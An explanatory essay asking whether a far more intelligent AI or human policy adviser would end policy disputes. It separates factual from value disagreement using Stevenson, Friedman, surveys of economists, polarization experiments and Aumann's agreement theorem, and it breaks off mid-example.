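# Would a far more intelligent adviser settle policy disputes, or would conflicting interests still decide them?

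## What does the thought experiment ask?

Suppose that everyone who makes policy or votes on it could consult an adviser, either a person or an AI system, far more intelligent than any human being. The adviser forecasts results and recommends policies but does not make the decisions. Would most policy disputes end, or would they go on much as before? People disagree over policy for at least two reasons, which this thought experiment separates. They may disagree about the facts, such as how a new tax would affect employment, or they may agree about the facts but want different things.

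Some people expect a far more intelligent adviser to end policy disputes, because they think these disputes rest on mistakes. The blogger Scott Alexander described this outlook in his 2018 Slate Star Codex post *Conflict Vs. Mistake*. To what he calls a "mistake theorist", the state is a sick patient and the parties are doctors arguing over the diagnosis. On this view, cleverer experts find the best policy, cleverer politicians choose the right experts, and cleverer voters elect those politicians. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are similarly hopeful about AI in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think that carefully chosen AI advice could be far better than people's judgment alone, including on politics and ethics, partly because AI social scientists would foresee a policy's effects. The researcher Carl Shulman made a detailed case for trusted AI advisers in a 2024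 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization.

Others expect the disputes to continue. Alexander's "conflict theorist" sees politics as a war between blocs with opposed interests, in which debate plays a minor part. An employee can argue with the boss about a raise, but both know they are on opposite sides, and the outcome depends mostly on how much power each has. On this view, a brilliant adviser would just help one side fight the other. Alexander caricatures such an adviser as an expert who argues on behalf of the rich that taxing them would make the Yellowstone supervolcano erupt.

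Alexander also allowed for subtler versions of both outlooks. A mistake theorist may think that the errors are simple and the people who make them are stupid, or that the questions are so complicated that nobody has enough evidence yet, as with the conflicting studies of minimum wages. A conflict theorist may believe in cartoon villains, or may see a clash between worldviews that each make sense, such as spreading modern industry to end poverty and preserving traditional cultures. A superintelligent adviser would test the subtler versions, since ordinary intelligence is enough to correct a simple error or recognize a villain.

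Many people hold a view in between. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, argued in Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence* (March 2026) that AI could make voters better informed and governments more capable, but that many political problems stem from conflicts of values and positions that "no amount of intelligence can undo".

### What the adviser knows, whom it serves and who listens

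People discussing a superintelligent adviser tend to conflate how much it knows, whose interests it serves, and whether anyone with power acts on its advice. Each can vary independently.

In one of Alexander's examples, a drug company owns a hospital and fires any doctor who prescribes a competitor's drugs. The doctors may understand medicine perfectly well, but a patient should still walk out because of the doctors' principal, meaning the person or body on whose behalf an adviser works. Alexander collected readers' replies to his essay in Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018). One reader wrote that when a powerful entity controls the experts and its interests run against the common good, conflict theory describes the situation exactly. Another pointed out that the people who believe the slides about the volcano are mistaken and could be persuaded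 by argument. Both readers have a point, since someone commissions the slides because of a conflict of interests, and the slides work because people mistakenly believe them. An honest adviser available to everyone would correct the mistake, but the conflict of interests would remain.

Power is also distinct from intelligence. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, argued in a 2026 essay that people who discuss AI often confuse the two. Physicists, for example, do not run the world. In Patel's account, Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate and the government gives him authority. An adviser who only recommends has no such authority and must rely on someone who does.

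In a newsletter essay that calls intelligence overrated, the historian H. W. Brands (2026) imagines a budget bot named Plato for the US House of Representatives. Plato would find out what every affected group wants, weigh how widely and how deeply people hold each view, simulate possible budgets and pick the one that best meets all the demands. The budget committee would ideally promise in advance to accept or reject the whole package, with no amendments. Lawmakers could then tell angry interest groups that the plan was the best for the country overall. All of Plato's influence would come from the committee's promise, because without it the bot's budget would be one more submission to the committee.

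### Disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude

If the adviser is completely honest and its audience attentive, the remaining question is what its knowledge could settle. The answer depends on a distinction between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude, which the American philosopher Charles Stevenson drew in a 1941 essay included in *Facts and Values* (1963). Two people disagree in belief when one thinks something true, the other thinks something incompatible with it, and neither is content to leave the other's belief unchallenged. Their beliefs cannot both be true, as when doctors dispute the cause of an illness. Two people disagree in attitude when one favors a thing, the other opposes it or favors it less, and neither is content to leave the other's attitude as it is. Stevenson's first example is two men who plan to dine together but like different restaurants,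 so their attitudes cannot both be satisfied.

An "attitude" here is any disposition for or against something. It includes a person's interests (what they stand to gain or lose) and values (what they think is good or right, including for other people). It does not include opinions about what others want. If one strategist thinks most voters will favor a tax and another thinks they won't, the strategists disagree in belief, even though their beliefs are about attitudes. A good enough forecaster could settle that disagreement without settling the voters' own disagreement about the tax.

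Most political arguments mix the two kinds. In Stevenson's main example, a union wants higher wages and a company refuses. The two sides may also dispute how far the cost of living has risen, or how much the company could pay and still make a profit. Stevenson argued that the difference in attitude nonetheless determines which facts are relevant and when the argument stops. If the company correctly points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will dismiss this, because it is unlikely to change how anyone feels about the present claim. Once the company comes round to the higher wage, the union stops arguing about living costs, whether or not the two sides ever agreed about them. If they agree on every fact and still want different wages, the dispute continues, and they may turn to arbitration or give up hope of a peaceful settlement.

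Facts still matter, because attitudes often depend on beliefs, as when a child stops wanting to touch a live coal on learning that it burns. Agreeing about the facts can therefore lead people to agree about what to do, and Stevenson thought it useful to argue as though it would. But he found no good reason to assume that it always will. Differences in temperament, early training or social status might keep two people disagreeing "even though both were possessed of the complete scientific truth". He called this a logical possibility and declined to say how likely it was. His argument therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who is sure that a perfect adviser would end disputes, but it does not predict that disputes would survive one.

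Stevenson also held emotivism, the theory that words like "good" and "wrong" largely express attitudes and influence other people's, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* explains. A reader can accept his distinction between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude without accepting emotivism. Philosophers who think moral claims are true or false will count some disputes over values as disagreements in belief, and a superintelligent adviser might also know more about morality than anyone else.

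### A simple model of advice

Decision theory has a standard formula that keeps belief and attitude in separate terms. The expected utility of an act, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is a weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. Utility measures how far a person prefers an outcome to the alternatives, and the weights are the outcomes' probabilities. For policies, the formula is:

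V_i(a) = Σ_s p_i(s) × u_i(a, s)

Here *a* is a policy and *s* is a possible outcome. p_i(s) is the probability that person *i* gives to *s*, and u_i(a, s) is how good or bad person *i* would consider policy *a* if *s* came about. Person *i* multiplies the two for each possible outcome, adds up the results, and prefers the policy with the highest total. The formula shows where advice goes in, though nobody votes by doing this sum.

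Honest advice changes the probabilities p_i and may add policies *a* that nobody had considered, but it does not by itself change the utilities u_i. One reason to treat the terms differently is that evidence bears only on the probabilities. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) make this point about trade in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. Nobody has a reason to object when two people trade because their tastes differ, since tastes cannot be wrong, but when they trade because their beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them may be mistaken.

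### The city water system

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama gives an example of what the model implies in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (October 2025). He had heard an engineer from a leading AI firm suggest that advanced AI would soon be able to provide clean drinking water to struggling cities in the developing world. Fukuyama replied that cities already know what a good water system looks like but face opposition. Residents do not want to pay more for water, unionized workers at the water authority fear losing their jobs to automation, and business owners do not want crews tearing up the streets. The finance minister has other priorities and cannot raise taxes. In many poor countries, "water mafias" also buy water where it is cheap, resell it at extortionate prices and are ready to use violence against anyone who interferes. Fukuyama wrote that a superintelligent machine might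 understand all this but would have no way of overcoming it.

We can assign invented payoffs to three of these groups, with zero meaning that things stay as they are. If the new system works, households gain 100, water workers lose 25 and private water sellers lose 35. If it fails, households lose 50 because they have paid for a system that doesn't work, while the workers and sellers lose nothing. At first everyone puts the chance of success at 0.3. Then an adviser they all trust studies the plans and shows that the chance is 0.9.

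| Group | If it works | If it fails | Expected value at 0.3 | Expected value at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households | +100 | −50 | −5 | +85 |
| Water workers | −25 | 0 | −7.5 | −22.5 |
| Private water sellers | −35 | 0 | −10.5 | −31.5 |
| All three | +40 | −50 | −23 | +31 |

For households, the expected value is 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50 = −5 at a 30% chance of success and 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = +85 at 90%. They start to support the project once the chance passes one in three. The workers and sellers never do, because their expected value is negative at any chance above zero and falls as the chance rises. The advice that wins over the households also triples the other two groups' stake in stopping the project.

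Before the advice, there was no dispute because all three groups opposed the system, though for contrary reasons. The households feared that it would fail, and the sellers feared that it would work. The adviser created a dispute by correcting an error that everyone shared. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) describe a purer case of an agreement that depends on error. Two men want to fight a duel, each confident of winning. Suppose each man values victory at 10 and defeat at −30. A man who puts his chance of winning at 0.9 expects 9 − 3 = 6 and fights. But the two men's chances cannot add up to more than one, so if they shared the same beliefs, at least one of them would have an even chance or worse. He would expect 5 − 15 = −10 at best and would stay at home. Better information ends the agreement to fight, and this time nobody should regret it.

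After the advice, the water system shows a net gain of 31. That total assumes that one unit means as much to a water seller as to a household, which is already a judgment about whose losses matter. A positive total also doesn't determine whether the city gets its pipes. It may get them if the households can outvote the other groups, but it may not if armed sellers control the streets.

The adviser could also add new policies to the list. A method of laying pipe without digging trenches would spare the business owners the torn-up streets, and a plan that compensated the workers and sellers out of the households' gain would be a different policy with different utilities. Fukuyama leaves more room for this than his conclusion suggests, because he says the missing piece is "an implementation plan to put it in place in city X", which an adviser can supply. His essay describes a general pattern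 and names no city where a known plan failed for lack of support, so it does not show how often a better-designed policy could avoid the opposition he lists.

The utilities are also less fixed than they look, because an apparent difference in attitude often depends partly on beliefs, which a patient adviser could identify and correct. The workers' loss of 25, for example, could be an average. Perhaps they think that a worker who loses the job has an even chance of finding another as good, and that failing to find one would mean a loss of 50. If the adviser shows them that the chance is nine in ten, the expected loss falls from 25 to 5, and their expected value at a 0.9 chance of success goes from −22.5 to −4.5. They still oppose the system, but they have much less reason to strike over it. The adviser would find it harder to reduce the sellers' loss, because they live on the high price of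 water and the new system would end that high price.

### Would you let the other side have it?

Brands thinks that greater intelligence would not settle most of what divides people. He writes that no amount of intelligence, human or artificial, will bring the two sides of the abortion debate together, because they start from different premises. Similarly, one person will put up with bureaucratic waste for the sake of public services and another will not, and neither is more intelligent. But some of his examples are partly disagreements about facts. He contrasts someone who sees inequality as a spur to personal betterment with someone who worries that it undermines democracy. Both views are partly claims about the effects of inequality, and an adviser could say a good deal about either.

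Brands offers two tests. In the first, readers consider whether more information, more intelligently conveyed, could talk them out of a position they hold strongly. Brands thinks a few people could honestly say yes. In the second, readers consider whether they would let their political opponents have the latest AI model. He observes that when people bring up intelligence in politics, it is nearly always to complain that the other side has too little of it. Anyone who really believes that their opponents disagree with them for lack of intelligence should let them have the model, since greater intelligence would bring them round. Brands grants that some people would, but he expects many others to see it as handing better weapons to the bad guys.

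Brands ran no survey, so the answers are his guesses. A refusal could also have more than one explanation. Someone who thinks the other side is just mistaken might still fear that it would use the model to win the next election first and examine its beliefs later, if at all. The test also involves giving the model to only one side, and a person could sensibly refuse that but welcome the thought experiment's arrangement, in which everyone has the adviser.

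The water example nevertheless supports Brands. Suppose the households consult the adviser first and learn that the system will very probably work. The sellers still put its chances at 0.3, so they expect to lose 10.5 and may not think the project worth a fight. If the sellers could consult the adviser too, they would learn that they stand to lose 31.5, and they might learn the best way to block the pipes. Because well-informed sellers would oppose them harder, the households could refuse to share the adviser even if they didn't think the sellers were stupid.

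## How much of policy disagreement is about facts?

The best-known case that policy disputes are mostly disagreements in belief is in Milton Friedman's 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. The essay distinguishes positive economics, which studies what is, from normative economics, which concerns what ought to be. Friedman judged that in the Western world, and particularly in the United States, differences over economic policy "among disinterested citizens" come mostly from different predictions about what a policy will do. Progress in economics could in principle remove these differences. He thought that differences in basic values, about which people "can ultimately only fight", play a smaller part.

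Friedman's main example was the minimum wage. He argued that nearly everyone in that debate wants people to earn a living wage. Supporters predict that a legal minimum will reduce poverty by raising low wages, while opponents predict that it will increase poverty by putting people out of work. If the two sides agreed about the effects, they might still differ over the law's political or social consequences, but Friedman thought they would be most of the way to a consensus. He said much the same of disputes over trade unions, tariffs and price controls, and even of socialism, where he thought much depended on how much cheaper large-scale production is.

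The word "disinterested" limits Friedman's claim considerably, because it excludes anyone who stands to gain or lose from the policy, such as the private sellers in the city water example. Friedman was comparing beliefs with values as sources of disagreement, and he could be right about that even if interests cause most disputes. He also called his judgment a factual one, which evidence could overturn.

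Friedman thought economists were slow to agree because they can rarely run a decisive experiment, so failed theories "are always cropping up again". If he was right, a far more intelligent adviser could do a lot to speed up agreement, provided it could draw firmer conclusions from the same messy evidence.

### What economists disagree about

Economists are a good test case because they know the evidence better than most people and seldom have a personal stake in the policies they study. In the summer of 1996, Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba surveyed labor economists and public economists (who study taxes and government spending) at the universities with the 40 leading economics departments in the United States, using a separate questionnaire for each group (*Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, 1998). Replies came from 65 labor economists, a response rate of 39%, and 69 public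 economists, a response rate of 66%.

Each questionnaire had about 25 questions, nearly all of three kinds. In the first, the economists rated policy proposals from 0 ("strongly oppose") to 100 ("strongly favor"). In the second, they gave their best estimates of economic quantities, such as the effect of a higher minimum wage on teenage employment. The third kind concerned values: whether to redistribute more income, whether to do so if it did not reduce efficiency, how to weigh efficiency against equity, and how far society or the individual is responsible for a person's welfare.

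The economists disagreed widely about policy. Of the 13 proposals in the two surveys, only a 25-cent increase in the gasoline tax had at least three quarters of respondents on the same side. For a typical proposal, answers varied about as much as they would if they were spread evenly along the scale.

To find out what lay behind this, Fuchs and colleagues combined the four values answers into a single left-right score and fitted an equation for each proposal:

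POLICY = b₀ + b₁ × VALUES + b₂ × ESTIMATES + error

They fitted the model three times, using the factual estimates alone, the values score alone, and both together. The table gives the share of the variation in policy opinions that each version accounted for.

| Proposal | Relevant estimate | Estimates only | Values only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | Teenage jobs lost | 3% | 51% | 51% |
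| End affirmative action | Share of the male-female wage gap due to discrimination | 20% | 28% | 36% |
| Make it easier to form unions | Unions' effects on wages and productivity | 11% | 36% | 41% |
| Raise the gasoline tax | How far drivers cut back when prices rise | 1% | 21% | 23% |
| Expand tax-favored retirement accounts | Their effect on national saving, and three other estimates | 18% | 19% | 31% |
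| Fund schools from state rather than local taxes | Effect on test scores | 24% | 11% | 27% |

The evidence is least favorable to Friedman on the minimum wage, his own example. The labor economists disagreed about its effects. Their median estimate was that a 10% increase would cut teenage employment by 1%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from no loss to a 3% loss. But an economist's estimate was almost no help in predicting whether they favored an increase, while the values score accounted for half the variation in support. Fuchs and colleagues suggest that labor economists may care more about who gains from a higher minimum wage than about the number of jobs. They also cite an earlier survey by Robert Whaples, in which economists who expected larger job losses were less supportive of an increase, though Whaples did not account for differences in values.

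On school funding, by contrast, economists who thought that state funding would raise test scores tended to favor it, and this belief explained their positions better than their values did. So the relative influence of beliefs and values depends on the issue, even among economists answering the same questionnaire.

These figures probably understate the role of beliefs. The values score combines four closely correlated answers, so errors in individual answers tend to cancel out. Most of the estimates, by contrast, are single numbers, and economists interpreted the questions differently. Some were unsure whether to count pensions when Fuchs and colleagues asked what share of net worth the richest 1% of households held, which the researchers had considered a plain question of fact. Such noise weakens the measured link between estimates and policy opinions. The survey also covered only a few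 of the facts that could matter to each proposal, and even the full equation left at least half of the variation in policy opinions unexplained in nearly every case.

Economists' agreement about how much unions raise wages comes close to showing what an adviser could achieve. Their estimates of most other quantities were widely scattered, and they were too sure of them. For a typical question in the labor survey, 41% of the ranges that respondents were 95% confident in did not include the group's average estimate. But the middle half of respondents put the effect of unions on wages between 10% and 15%. Fuchs and colleagues credit this agreement to the economist H. Gregg Lewis, who spent many years working out why studies of unions had reached different results. A superintelligent adviser might do the same for thousands of questions. Yet the economists were about as divided over making unions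 easier to form as over the other proposals. Some of that division came from disagreement about whether unions make firms more productive, but agreement about wages was clearly not enough to settle the policy.

Fuchs had found a similar pattern among 50 leading health economists in 1996. They mostly agreed about what determines people's health and what drives health spending, but disagreed about health policy, and their few factual disagreements seemed to play no part in the policy ones. The economist Robin Hanson wrote in the blog post *On Policy, Fact Experts Ignore Facts* that he opens his health economics course each year by showing students these surveys, to assure them that learning the data will not change their opinions.

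### Why another survey found a consensus

Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They studied a panel of 41 prominent economists of different ages and politics, which the University of Chicago's business school had assembled from the top seven departments. Each week the panel received a statement on a current economic question, and members could agree, disagree or say they were uncertain. Across 80 questions, only 6% of the answers contradicted the majority view, and on 32 questions none did.

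The panelists agreed most where there was most research. On questions with a large academic literature, the share of uncertain answers was about 25 percentage points lower than on questions with none, and the share of dissenting answers was 8 points lower. The panel split most evenly over whether cheap natural gas from fracking would significantly increase American exports of manufactured goods. That question has no obvious partisan side, but it had attracted little research at the time.

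Gordon and Dahl also checked whether the panelists split into conservative and liberal camps. They picked out the questions where one answer suited a free-market outlook and the other suited a concern with inequality or market failure. Every panelist appeared equally likely to give the free-market answer, whereas if there were two camps, some panelists would have consistently given it and others would have consistently rejected it. Economists from the same department or doctoral program were no more likely to agree with each other than with anyone else, but economists with the same specialty were.

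Both surveys can be right, because they measured different things. Fuchs and colleagues asked specialists whether they favored or opposed a policy. Many of the Chicago statements were about what a policy or an event would do, so a panelist could answer them without judging whether the result was good. An older survey of 464 economists, by Richard Alston, James Kearl and Michael Vaughan (1992), included both types of question. It found considerable consensus overall, but on its seven questions about what the government should do, the answers split almost evenly three ways.

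The amount of disagreement also depends on how answers are scored. Gordon and Dahl did not count "uncertain" as disagreement. Asked whether the Federal Reserve's new policies would raise growth by at least one percentage point in 2012, 41% of the panel were uncertain and 54% disagreed to some degree. Gordon and Dahl counted this as a consensus because nobody agreed. On a scale from 0 to 100, the same panel would have looked more divided.

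Together, the surveys support half of Friedman's claim. Experts' predictions converge as evidence accumulates, much as he hoped. But economists who make similar predictions can still want different policies, as they did on several issues in the 1996 surveys, including the minimum wage.

### Do citizens share the same goals?

The general public may differ from economists and disagree mainly about how to reach shared goals, at least on the issues most people consider most important, such as prosperity and safety. On this view, voters often mistake disagreements about facts for disagreements about values. Someone who finds a fact self-evident may not realize that opponents dispute it, and so may conclude that they have bad values.

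There is some evidence of such misreading. In a poll by NORC at the University of Chicago, reported in Capitol City Now's *Democrats and Republicans share core values but still distrust each other*, about nine in ten members of each party considered values such as compassion, fairness and personal responsibility important, but only about a third thought the other side shared them. However, people can call both fairness and responsibility important without choosing between them. Policy disputes arise when people have to give up some of one for the other, which the poll did not measure. When Fuchs and colleagues had economists weigh efficiency against equity, their answers varied.

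A better test would ask people about specific values and effects, policy by policy. Noray, Noray and Zhu (2025) registered such a project, *Political Polarization*, in August 2025. They planned to survey 1,500 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, about value statements connected with particular policies, and to have them guess how members of the other party would answer. They would then tell some participants the true answers to see whether those participants felt more warmly toward their opponents. In June 2026, Noray and colleagues registered a follow-up with 2,000 people. The registry lists both studies as in development until the end of 2026 and gives no results.

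### What happens when people learn the facts

Roderik Rekker (2024), in *Factual belief polarization between Democrats and Republicans*, measured beliefs and goals in the same units. He recruited 2,253 Americans and asked them, for example, what percentage of the federal budget goes to defense and what percentage should. He also asked how many times more the richest tenth of households earn than the poorest tenth, and how large that multiple should be. The answers show whether the parties disagree more about how things are or about how they should be.

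How much of the disagreement was about facts varied by issue. On climate change, Democrats and Republicans differed much more over whether humans are the main cause than over how sure we should be before the government acts. On income and defense, they were about as divided in their beliefs as in their ideals. Members of both parties wanted a smaller income gap than they thought existed, although Republicans thought the existing gap was smaller than Democrats did. Immigration was the only issue on which the parties differed mainly in their ideals. Members of both had a fairly accurate idea of the number of immigrants but wanted different numbers.

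Giving people the correct figures did not narrow the gap between the parties' policy attitudes on any of the four issues, even though three involved a large disagreement in belief that an adviser might resolve. Rekker gave the figures to a randomly chosen group before asking for their opinions, such as whether to spend more or less on defense. The group read that the richest tenth earn 18 times as much as the poorest tenth, that immigrants and their children make up 26% of the population, that climate scientists are more than 99% sure humans are the main cause of climate change, and that defense takes 11% of the federal budget.

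The defense question suggests one reason. Most people greatly overestimated how much of the budget goes to defense, Democrats most of all. Suppose a Democrat believes that defense takes 30% of the budget and should take 20%, and then learns that it takes 11%. If the 20% was meant literally, this person should now want to nearly double defense spending. But in the experiment, Democrats who had seen the true figure typically named an ideal slightly below it, and most Republicans named one somewhat above. The parties' ideals moved closer together, but they still disagreed about whether to cut defense. People seem to have known whether they wanted less or more and then picked a number to match.

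This is only weak evidence against a superintelligent adviser. A single sentence in an online survey is very different from patient advice that people have learned to trust. The figures also described the present situation, not what a policy would do, and a voter can reasonably think that the size of the defense budget has little bearing on whether the next aircraft carrier is worth buying. Some other corrections had more effect in earlier experiments that Rekker reviews. Californian Republicans became more favorable to progressive taxes after learning how unequal incomes in their state were, and Americans became more willing to fund foreign aid when they learned how little of the budget it takes. But Danes who received accurate information about immigrants did not change their views on immigration, and Americans who learned the true share of the budget spent on welfare did not change their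 views on welfare.

Some partisans may give survey answers that flatter their party even when they know better. In experiments reported by Inside Story, an Australian magazine, small payments for correct answers cut the gap between Republicans and Democrats by about 55% to 60%. More people also said they didn't know, which suggests that some had been filling gaps in their knowledge with the party line. PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020) describes a later experiment that also paid some participants for accuracy and let everyone read a news article first. A substantial divide remained. Surveys therefore probably exaggerate how much partisans' beliefs differ, and an adviser would change nothing by correcting an insincere answer.

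### Officials who know more

Voters have little reason to study policy, since one vote rarely matters. Officials have more reason, and better access to experts. *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized* (Lee, Nyhan and colleagues, 2021) compared the answers of 743 state and local officials, surveyed in 2017, with those of the public. Three quarters of the officials were elected, and the rest were senior staff and administrators. The questions covered eight facts, including how common voter fraud is, whether genetically modified food is safe and how much of the federal income tax the richest 1% pay.

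Officials were more accurate than the public on all eight. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average lead ranged from 0.09 to 0.16. But the gap between Democratic and Republican officials was generally no smaller than the gap between Democrats and Republicans in the public, and on voter fraud it was larger.

Officials can be more accurate than the public and still be just as divided by party. Suppose Democrats in the public score 0.5 on some question and Republicans 0.7. If Democratic officials score 0.6 and Republican officials 0.8, both groups of officials know more, but the gap is still 0.2. Neither party was better informed on every topic. Among the public, Republicans did better on the questions about health spending and taxes on the rich, and Democrats did better on climate change.

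The gap would disappear, however, if everyone scored 1, which represents complete accuracy. Officials were still some way from that, so the survey shows only that a moderate improvement in knowledge need not bring the parties together. It also compares different people at one time rather than following people as they become better informed. People who run for office may be more partisan to begin with, which could hide any moderating effect of what they learn on the job.

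### The dispute over AI risk

All these surveys covered facts that experts already know. Many current policy disputes are about the future, on which experts themselves disagree. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied one such dispute, over AI's risks, using the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview show whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. They used several language models to break down what guests had said into premises and to fill in premises left unstated. A premise could be a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgment. They then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for "root" disagreements, those that would remain if the pair settled everything else.

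Claims about causes made up 40% of the root disagreements about whether AI threatens human survival, forecasts made up 26%, and value judgments made up 11%. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable. But LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and Yampolskiy does not think anyone can guarantee permanent control of it. Forecasts made up 48% of the root disagreements about jobs, and value judgments made up 7%.

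Values and definitions seemed to matter more in the debate about AI companions than in the other two, though there were too few speakers to rule out chance. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a companion app, argued that conversations with AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute the reductions she had measured, but he thought real human contact was better.

The first two debates fit Friedman's view, since an adviser who could forecast the course of AI could address most of what the guests disagreed about. However, the method can only find disagreements that show up in arguments. A guest who expects to make a fortune from AI is unlikely to offer this as a premise, and a language model filling in the argument's missing steps is unlikely to add it. The method therefore leaves out interests from the start, as Friedman did by considering disinterested citizens. People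 explaining their reasoning on a podcast may also rely more on evidence than people bargaining over a law.

### Does greater ability narrow factual disputes?

If more intelligent people already agreed more about policy, that would be some reason to hope a superintelligent adviser could reduce disagreement, though it would not necessarily make its listeners more intelligent. In *Intelligence Makes People Think Like Economists* (2010), the economists Bryan Caplan and Stephen Miller used the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans that includes a short vocabulary test. They found that people with higher scores were more likely to share economists' views on economic questions, and that education mattered much less once they accounted for those scores. If intelligence moves people of all parties toward the experts, more of it should reduce disagreement. But people who agree with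 economists may still be wrong, especially about policy, on which economists themselves disagree.

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and colleagues reported a much less hopeful result in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013). They showed 1,111 Americans a table of results from an imaginary trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream did harm, since only 75% of its users improved, against 84% of the others, but this is easy to miss because 223 is the largest number in the table. As one would expect, people who were good with numbers more often got this right.

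Other participants saw the same figures relabeled to show whether crime had gone up or down in cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns and in cities that had not. This time, skill with numbers helped people mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. When the tempting wrong answer suited them, even skilled people tended to accept it. So liberals and conservatives who were good with numbers disagreed more about what the table showed than those who were bad with them. Kahan attributed this to motivated reasoning, in which people use their abilities to defend a conclusion they already favor.

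Later work has cast doubt on the claim about ability. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) tested a large, representative sample of Americans and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. Rekker's experiment also showed little sign that the effect of learning the facts depended on education or interest in politics. So it is far from certain that greater ability makes partisans more biased, but it doesn't reliably lead them to agree either.

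Training and incentives may matter more than raw ability. Lee and colleagues cite another study by Kahan, in which judges showed less political bias in legal reasoning than law students or the public. Judges have years of practice at setting their sympathies aside, and others check their work. The economists in Gordon and Dahl's panel likewise agreed most in the fields they shared. Aumann's agreement theorem says that ideally rational people who start from the same assumptions cannot knowingly keep disagreeing about a fact, but the people in these experiments were far from ideally rational.

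### Why the split is hard to measure

Motivated reasoning makes it hard to say how much disagreement is about facts, because a disagreement in attitude can produce a disagreement in belief. Barron, Becker and Huck tested this in *Motivated political reasoning* (2025). In January 2020 they asked Americans how likely six factual statements were to be true, on subjects such as migration, abortion and the treatment of animals. One was that all countries benefit economically from the free movement of labor. A randomly chosen half of the participants first said how far they agreed with six related moral statements, such as that people should be free to migrate between countries. This made them think about their values without giving them new information.

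Seeing the moral statements was enough to push left and right further apart on the facts. The average gap between them was 0.27 points on a five-point scale among people who had not seen the statements and 0.47, about three quarters larger, among those who had. The overall spread of beliefs hardly changed, because people on the left and the right moved in opposite directions. Barron and colleagues had chosen factual statements on which scientists have no clear consensus, which left people free to believe what they liked. They also had not planned this exact comparison in detail before the experiment, and two related predictions failed.

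In another version of the study, participants knew while they answered that they would next divide $3 between themselves and a charity connected with each issue. Anyone who wanted to keep the money had a reason to play down the facts that favored the charity, but on average people did not. The sum was small, and the result may not hold for someone whose job depends on a policy.

Beliefs can also influence values. An economist who thinks that redistribution badly damages the economy may come to care less about equality as a result. Fuchs and colleagues doubted this possibility but could not find a test that would rule it out. Their labor survey gives a small hint of it, because the half of respondents who answered the factual questions before the policy questions were less willing to raise welfare benefits than the half who answered in the opposite order. In a reply to Hanson's post, Caplan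 similarly suggested that learning facts may change people's values and so indirectly change which policies they support. If so, the 1996 surveys overstated how much policy disagreement comes from values rather than beliefs.

Party loyalty may shape both people's values and their beliefs about facts. According to a researcher interviewed in the Niskanen Center's *How political values and social influence drive polarization*, Democrats say they value equality because Democrats are supposed to, and Republicans say they value moral traditionalism for the same reason. In an experiment that the Berlin School of Economics describes, participants rated members of their own party as about 9 percentage points more credible than members of the other, although the researchers had picked statements on which both parties were equally accurate. Two people who get their facts from different sources can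 come to disagree even if neither distorts the evidence to fit their values.

A survey that finds two groups disagreeing about a fact does not show that an adviser could end their policy dispute by settling that fact. People who based their view of the policy on a factual belief should change that view when the belief changes, but people who formed the view first may accept the correction and find another reason for it. Researchers can try to distinguish these cases by asking people what they would think if the facts were different. In their 2025 survey, Noray and colleagues asked whether people would switch sides on a policy if they knew for certain that it had some benefit or drawback, which is nearly the situation of someone with a perfect adviser.

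But people may not know what would change their minds. Rekker asked how certain we should be that humans are causing climate change before the government spends heavily to stop it, and the median Republican answered about 75%. Republicans who had just read that scientists were more than 99% certain were no more willing to act. Many also asked for more certainty than Republicans who had not seen the figure.

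## Would better reasoning bring people to the same values?

The people in Rekker's experiment were ordinary reasoners, and a far more intelligent adviser might help them reason better. Robert Aumann's agreement theorem describes what perfect reasoning would achieve for disagreements in belief. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Aumann proved that two perfect reasoners must give an event the same probability if they share a prior (the probabilities they would assign before receiving any private information) and their current estimates, called posteriors, are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that both people know the two estimates, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

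Aumann's example uses a coin of unknown bias. Two people start out thinking every bias is equally likely, and each privately sees one toss. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw. Both then know there was one head and one tail, so both change their estimate to 1/2.

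An estimate doesn't always reveal so much. Someone who had seen three heads and one tail would also arrive at 2/3, so two people who don't know how many tosses the other saw may need to exchange estimates several times. Aumann's result implies that they will keep revising until their estimates match.

Knowing each other's estimates is not enough to make people agree, as another of his examples shows. Suppose there are four equally likely cases, a policy works in cases 1 and 4, and the truth is case 1. Ann can tell only that it is case 1 or 2, so she estimates the policy's chance of working at 1/2. Bob can tell only that it is not case 4, so his estimate is 1/3. Each can work out the other's estimate, and they still disagree. But Bob cannot rule out case 3, in which Ann would be unable to tell case 3 from case 4 and so would not know whether his estimate was 1/3 or 1. If Bob says "1/3", Ann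 learns that he has ruled out case 4. In case 3 she would then know the policy fails, so when she answers "1/2", Bob can rule out case 3 and moves to 1/2 as well.

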